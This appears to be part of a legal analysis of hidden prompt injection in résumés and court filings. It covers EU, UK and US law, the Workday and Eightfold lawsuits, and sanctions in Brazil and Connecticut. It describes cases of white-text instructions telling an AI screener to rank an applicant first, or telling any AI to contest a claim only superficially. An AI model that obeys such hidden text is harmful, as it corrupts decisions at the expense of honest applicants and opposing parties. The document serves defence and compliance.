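Under Article 15, builders must make high-risk systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the results by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent and detect inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden order in a résumé to rank the applicant first fits this description well, because an employer who invites applicants to send résumés does not authorise them to give the software orders.

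Hidden lists of skills are far more common and are a harder case. If the applicant has the skills, counting them is arguably not an error. If the applicant lacks them, the result is wrong, but it would have been just as wrong had the skills been listed in plain view. Courts have not been able to settle this because Article 15 does not yet apply to these systems.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no maximum success rate for attacks. It leaves the details to technical standards, which are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The others were still in development, so a builder cannot yet look up how well a résumé screener must resist hidden commands.

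Human oversight is a second defence against manipulation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires builders to enable the people overseeing a system to notice anomalies, disregard or reverse a result, and stay aware that they may trust the system too much. A recruiter who sees only a score cannot easily notice manipulation, because any sign of it is likely to be in the model's written reasons, if it appears at all. A system that also shows the reasons, the extracted text and the original page would give the recruiter a better chance.

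The deployer's duty over input data is less clear. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits it to data the deployer controls. An employer chooses whether its software receives everything in a résumé file or only what a person can see. That seems enough control to make removing hidden text part of its duty. However, the article does not mention removing text, and an employer could argue that it controls nothing in a résumé because the applicant wrote it.

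Monitoring could matter more for false accusations than for successful cheating. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. One applicant gaining a few places by cheating would hardly meet that test, but a detector repeatedly flagging people with foreign names might, because this could amount to discrimination.

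### What applies in December 2026

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Articles 14, 15 and 26, so an employer who ignores them is not yet breaking the Act.

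Many systems will remain exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to those already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exemption depends on when the product went on the market, not when a customer buys it. If a company launches a résumé screener in November 2027, an employer who first buys it in 2029 can still benefit, as long as the design has stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

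This exemption gives builders a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Replacing the LLM inside a screener looks like a significant change of design, although the European Union does not give this example. A builder who wanted to keep the exemption might therefore postpone an upgrade that would make the screener harder to fool, since resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model.

Article 86, the right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is not in the postponed part of the Act. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is postponed. The exemption for existing systems also seems to cover every screener in use today. An applicant rejected this month can ask for an explanation under Article 86, but the employer has a strong argument that it does not owe one yet.

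Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 2(11) of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows EU countries to keep rules that protect workers better than the Act does.

### Decisions made without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus on AI left it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

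The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants can hardly refuse. An employer relying on a contract or consent must also let the person give their side, contest the decision, and get a human to intervene.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an employer can't avoid it by having someone click a button at the end. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose score determines which résumés an employer reads.

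Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Employers no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, though they do need a lawful reason to use the data, and stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement".

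The British data protection regulator has evidence of managers who barely look at low-rated candidates, which suggests that employers can easily misjudge whether a person or the software is making the decision. If a manager glances at a red label and rejects the person, the software has in effect made the decision, and the employer owes the candidate safeguards it may not know about. The regulator's earlier audits of suppliers of recruitment tools, published in November 2024, produced nearly 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and others guessed gender and ethnicity from names.

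Ofqual, which regulates qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels in England, said in April 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its regulations, because they require human judgement. It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Its position does not cover ordinary homework or university coursework. The AI Act, by contrast, allows AI to mark work at every level of education but requires the builder and the school to meet its duties for high-risk systems.

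Ofqual's rule would limit the damage from hidden instructions in an answer, because a human marker would also have to judge the answer. The marker could still miss the manipulation, especially if they see the AI's mark first.

### Rejected because of a template

Suppose an applicant in Dublin uses a free résumé template that contains a line of white text listing several skills. She does not know the line is there. An employer's detector finds it, and the system rejects her before anyone opens the file.

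Under the GDPR, the employer should have told the applicant before she applied that it made automated decisions, how they worked in general and what they could mean for her. It also needed one of the three exceptions, most plausibly necessity for a contract. European data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. But rejecting people automatically for hidden text is harder to justify, because the employer could remove the text and score the rest, or have a person check the flags, which would take little time.

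During screening, the employer could have kept the decision out of Article 22 by meaningfully involving a person, who would need to see the hidden line, consider innocent explanations and be free to reverse the result. The surest way to learn about the template would be to ask the applicant about the line. If the AI Act's duties already applied, the employer would also have to tell her it was using a high-risk system, assign a competent person to oversee it and keep the logs. Several flagged résumés with the same hidden line would suggest a shared template, and good monitoring should detect that.

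The rejected applicant can demand that a person review the decision, and she can explain where the text came from and contest the outcome. She can also ask how the employer reached the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. The employer should therefore show her the line that caused the rejection, and a reply that she "did not meet the criteria" would not be enough.

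She may also be able to correct her record if it says that she tried to cheat, which is inaccurate, and not just that her file contained hidden text. That accusation could harm her again if she applies for another job at the same company. Employers might reply that it is an opinion, and it is uncertain how far the right to correction extends to opinions.

None of this guarantees her an interview. If the employer has already filled the post, she can seek compensation under the GDPR, but she must show that she suffered harm, and it may be hard to prove that she would have got the job.

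The same rejection would be easier to justify in Manchester, because the employer would not have to show that an automated decision was necessary. The employer would still have to process her data fairly, and she would have similar rights to an explanation and a human review.

The law is least clear if a recruiter did look at her file, but only for a few seconds. If that counts as meaningful involvement, she loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22 or its British replacement. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act could still entitle her to an explanation, though not to a new decision, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output. She may not get an explanation if the employer's system was on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed.

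Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies who is responsible for text in an application that the applicant did not know about. An employer may reasonably expect applicants to check what they send, but they can't see hidden text without special effort. The GDPR's general fairness requirement favours asking the applicant about the text before rejecting them, though it does not expressly require this.

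## US hiring law and the penalties for hidden instructions

No general US statute addresses the manipulation of AI evaluators or requires deployers to guard against it. The EU's AI Act will eventually require developers of hiring software to make it resistant to manipulation. American employers and software companies must work out their duties from older laws on discrimination and consumer reports, and from newer state and city rules on AI.

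The federal government has tried to limit the state rules, so far with little effect on employers. A Justice Department task force set up to challenge state AI laws had not filed a case against any of them by September 2026, according to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The most detailed AI bill drafted in Congress would leave states free to regulate how employers use AI.

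### Who is liable for a screening tool

*Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case about hiring software, concerns discrimination rather than manipulation, but it may settle who is responsible for a screening tool's mistakes. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which makes human resources software, instead of the employers. He and three other applicants now allege discrimination by race, age, sex and disability. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

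In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the applicants argue that it acted as the employers' agent (Seyfarth, 2024). *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that Lin's reasoning depended on whether the software takes part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. By contrast, a company that makes spreadsheet software is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40.

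The same distinction could decide who is liable for wrongly penalizing an applicant over hidden text. If Workday's own AI treated a line of white text as cheating and marked the applicant down, the applicant could try to sue Workday. If an employer had set a rule to reject every file with white text, that would be the employer's own choice, like the age filter in the spreadsheet. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

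Lin has since ruled for the applicants on two important questions. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, as well as employees, from neutral practices that disadvantage older people. Two federal appeals courts had held the opposite, according to HR Dive, but their decisions do not bind courts in California. In June she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law even for jobs outside the state, because the applicants allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that Workday's liability under this law would depend on its own conduct, not on whether the employer was liable.

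Workday has won two disputes over evidence. It can keep confidential the results of bias tests that its lawyers directed, and it doesn't have to hand over employers' applicant data, which it stores in accounts it isn't free to open. Strydom concludes that employers cannot count on a vendor's tests to defend their own decisions. The same would apply to tests for manipulation.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.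 This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### Whether applicants may see and correct their scores

A second lawsuit does not depend on proving bias. In January 2026, two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 for employers. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* alleges that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity that applicants never included in their applications, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to dispute their scores before employers use them.

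The applicants rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that regulates companies that compile reports on people, including background checks for employers. An employer must get the applicant's permission before using such a report. Before rejecting anyone because of it, the employer must send a warning with a copy of the report. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer must then wait a reasonable time and send a second notice if it goes ahead with the rejection. The applicant can dispute errors while the employer waits.

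Eightfold replies that it sells software which employers build into their own systems, and that the Act does not cover software that analyses what people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies gathering data in secret. The source of the data could decide the case. A program that only compares a résumé with a job posting resembles a recruiter's own tool, but adding information from elsewhere makes it more like a background check. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September.

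If the applicants win, people whom a detector wrongly marks as cheats could find out in time to object. The Act would do much less for an honest applicant who loses a place to someone with a manipulated résumé. It requires reporting companies to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, but it gives people rights only over reports about themselves. The honest applicant's own report may be accurate, and the person with the inflated score has no reason to complain.

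### What four state and city rules require

California expressly applied its anti-discrimination regulations to automated hiring decisions in 2025. Illinois did the same by amending its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773. New York City's Local Law 144 is older and regulates the tools themselves. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one.

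| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Notice | Records | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | Optional, but bias testing or its absence can count as evidence | Not required | Four years | Not required |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Employers must tell applicants and employees that they use AI | No special rule | Not required |
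| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yearly independent bias audit | Before use | Published summary of the audit | Not required |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required | Before use, and again within 30 days of a rejection | Three years | On request after a rejection, where commercially reasonable |

Some details are still unsettled. Illinois proposed rules in May 2026 on what an employer's notice must contain, then withdrew them on 2 June. Colorado published draft rules in August and took comments until late October. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the original Colorado law in court, with the Justice Department's support, and may challenge the new one once the rules are final. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations in California will require employers to disclose more when software replaces human decisions about jobs, and in many cases to let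 people opt out.

Most of these rules would not reveal that a system is easy to manipulate. New York's audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If hidden text worked equally well for everyone, the comparison would look the same whether or not applicants used it. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants about the AI, which does not test the system but does alert applicants that they could try to influence it.

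Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires builders to tell deployers about a system's known limitations and risks. A builder that knows its résumé screener obeys hidden instructions would struggle to argue that this isn't a limitation. But the duty covers only what the builder knows, so one that never tests its screener against manipulation has nothing to disclose.

The Colorado law also sets a stricter standard for human review than many employers follow. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. A reviewer who opens the original résumé could recognise a harmless watermark or notice that a hidden skill is also listed openly. However, only people with an adverse outcome can ask for a review, so nobody has to re-examine an applicant whom hidden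 text lifted to the top of the list.

It is unclear how far the Colorado law covers detectors of hidden text. The law exempts activities related to cybersecurity technology, and an employer could argue that blocking prompt injection is cybersecurity. As with the EU's exemption for narrow tasks, the argument is stronger for a program that only removes hidden text than for one whose flags lead directly to rejections. Even if the law covers a detector, applicants' right to correct inaccurate data does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores", and an employer might say that a suspicion of cheating is one of these.

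Only the state attorney general can enforce Colorado's notice and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Rejected applicants cannot sue a company for breaching these duties, but they can still sue for discrimination under existing law.

### How a ban on hidden text could discriminate

An employer's rule of rejecting every applicant whose résumé contains hidden text could be unlawful if it excludes many more people from one race, sex or other protected group, even though the rule sounds neutral. In US law, this is called disparate impact, and it does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

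In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 200 applications from members of each of two ethnic groups, A and B, and none of the applicants is trying to cheat. Many applicants in Group B used a résumé template from the same community job centre, and it contains a few invisible words. The employer's detector rejects every applicant whose file contains invisible text.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
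| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and rejected | 10 | 50 |
| Share who pass | 95% | 75% |

Group B's pass rate is about 79 percent of Group A's (75 ÷ 95). Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a figure below 80 percent suggests disparate impact. The employer would then have to show that the rule was job-related and necessary for the business. It could say that it wants honest staff, but the rule has not identified anyone dishonest. The employer also had milder options, such as removing the invisible words before scoring.

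Real detectors flag far fewer people. If this one flagged 1 percent of Group A and 3 percent of Group B, the pass rates would be 99 and 97 percent, and their ratio would be 98 percent. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the detector would wrongly reject 100 people from Group A and 300 from Group B. An auditor who checked only the ratio would miss this difference, which is far too large to attribute to chance. Courts consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

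No published evidence shows that detectors treat protected groups this unequally, and the group differences in hireEZ's résumé data were small. But the risk is plausible because some detectors have trouble with foreign letters and unusual formatting. Disability law may also matter. Lin has allowed one applicant to argue that Workday's tools use gaps in employment, which can result from medical leave, as a stand-in for disability. A detector could invite a similar claim if it mistook text added for screen readers as an attempt to cheat.

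The legal risk also depends on where the employer is and who brings the case. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits only intentional discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The memo may affect which cases the government brings, but applicants can still sue, as Mobley and the others are doing.

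### What can happen to the person who hides the text

The usual penalty for an applicant is rejection, which American employers are generally free to impose as long as they don't unlawfully discriminate. Someone who has already been hired can be dismissed, because in most of the United States an employer can dismiss a person for almost any reason that is not illegal. Application forms also commonly warn that false statements are grounds for dismissal. This warning clearly covers an invented qualification hidden in white text. A hidden list of real skills or a hidden instruction to the software contains no false statement, so an employer who wants to rely on the form in those cases should make it mention hidden text. There appears to be no documented case of an employer dismissing someone for hidden text in a résumé.

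*AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the American law firm Mintz, describes the hidden skills and work history in the hireEZ study as fabricated, but the researchers did not check whether applicants had the skills. An employer should check before accusing an applicant of lying.

The clearest penalties so far have come from courts. On 12 May 2026 the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, punished two lawyers who had hidden a command in white text in an employment claim. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*, which draws on a translation of the ruling, says the text came to light when the judge reviewed the claim with Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian courts use. A Brazilian labour court's notice, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), reports that the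 system identified the attempt and alerted the judge. According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the court held that the lawyers had offended the dignity of the judicial process and fined them jointly 10 percent of the value of the claim.

The hidden text instructed any AI to contest the claim only superficially and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The court treated this as an attempt to manipulate its own AI, but contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have hoped that their opponents would use a chatbot to draft the defence. The court punished the attempt even though the instruction failed.

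A labour tribunal in the Brazilian state of Bahia later fined another lawyer for a hidden prompt that Galileu detected, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). In the United States, a man representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* hid tiny white text in filings to a Connecticut court, telling any AI to favour his side. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the court as saying that the documents seemed to have extra white space. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the court revoked his right to file electronically. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) says the court does not use AI, so the instructions could not have influenced its decision.

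These cases are a poor guide to what a job applicant risks. Courts have special powers to punish people who abuse their procedures, and lawyers owe courts a professional duty of honesty. An employer can reject or dismiss someone but cannot fine them.

### What employment lawyers advise

Employment lawyers mostly recommend the same precautions against hidden text as security researchers. The law firm Mintz tells employers to check uploaded files for invisible text, ask vendors how they defend against prompt injection, and not let AI make final decisions about hiring or discipline. It calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard because such review helps against both manipulation and bias. Review helps against both only if somebody checks the high scores as well as the rejections.

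Ohio Employer Law Blog adds that employers should test their own systems with simple injections and log what the AI reviewed and produced. An employer who finds a hidden instruction should stop the affected process, preserve the file and the logs, and work out what the AI did as a result. Good records would help the employer justify a rejection and help an applicant show that the text was harmless. Neither source recommends asking the applicant for an explanation.

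Epstein Becker Green advises employers to list every AI tool they use, including those built into larger software packages, and to check which state and city rules apply to each. Strydom recommends that employers record which AI features they switched on, what criteria they set and why. If Lin's distinction between Workday's AI and the employer's own criteria stands, such a record could determine who has to defend a decision.

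Employers should also check whether their vendor contracts limit the vendor's liability to the subscription fee. From January 2027, Colorado will void contract terms that make the builder of an AI tool pay for discrimination caused by a company that uses it, or the reverse. The law makes an exception for builders whose customers use a tool in ways the builder never intended, so an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen résumés may have to pay for any resulting discrimination.
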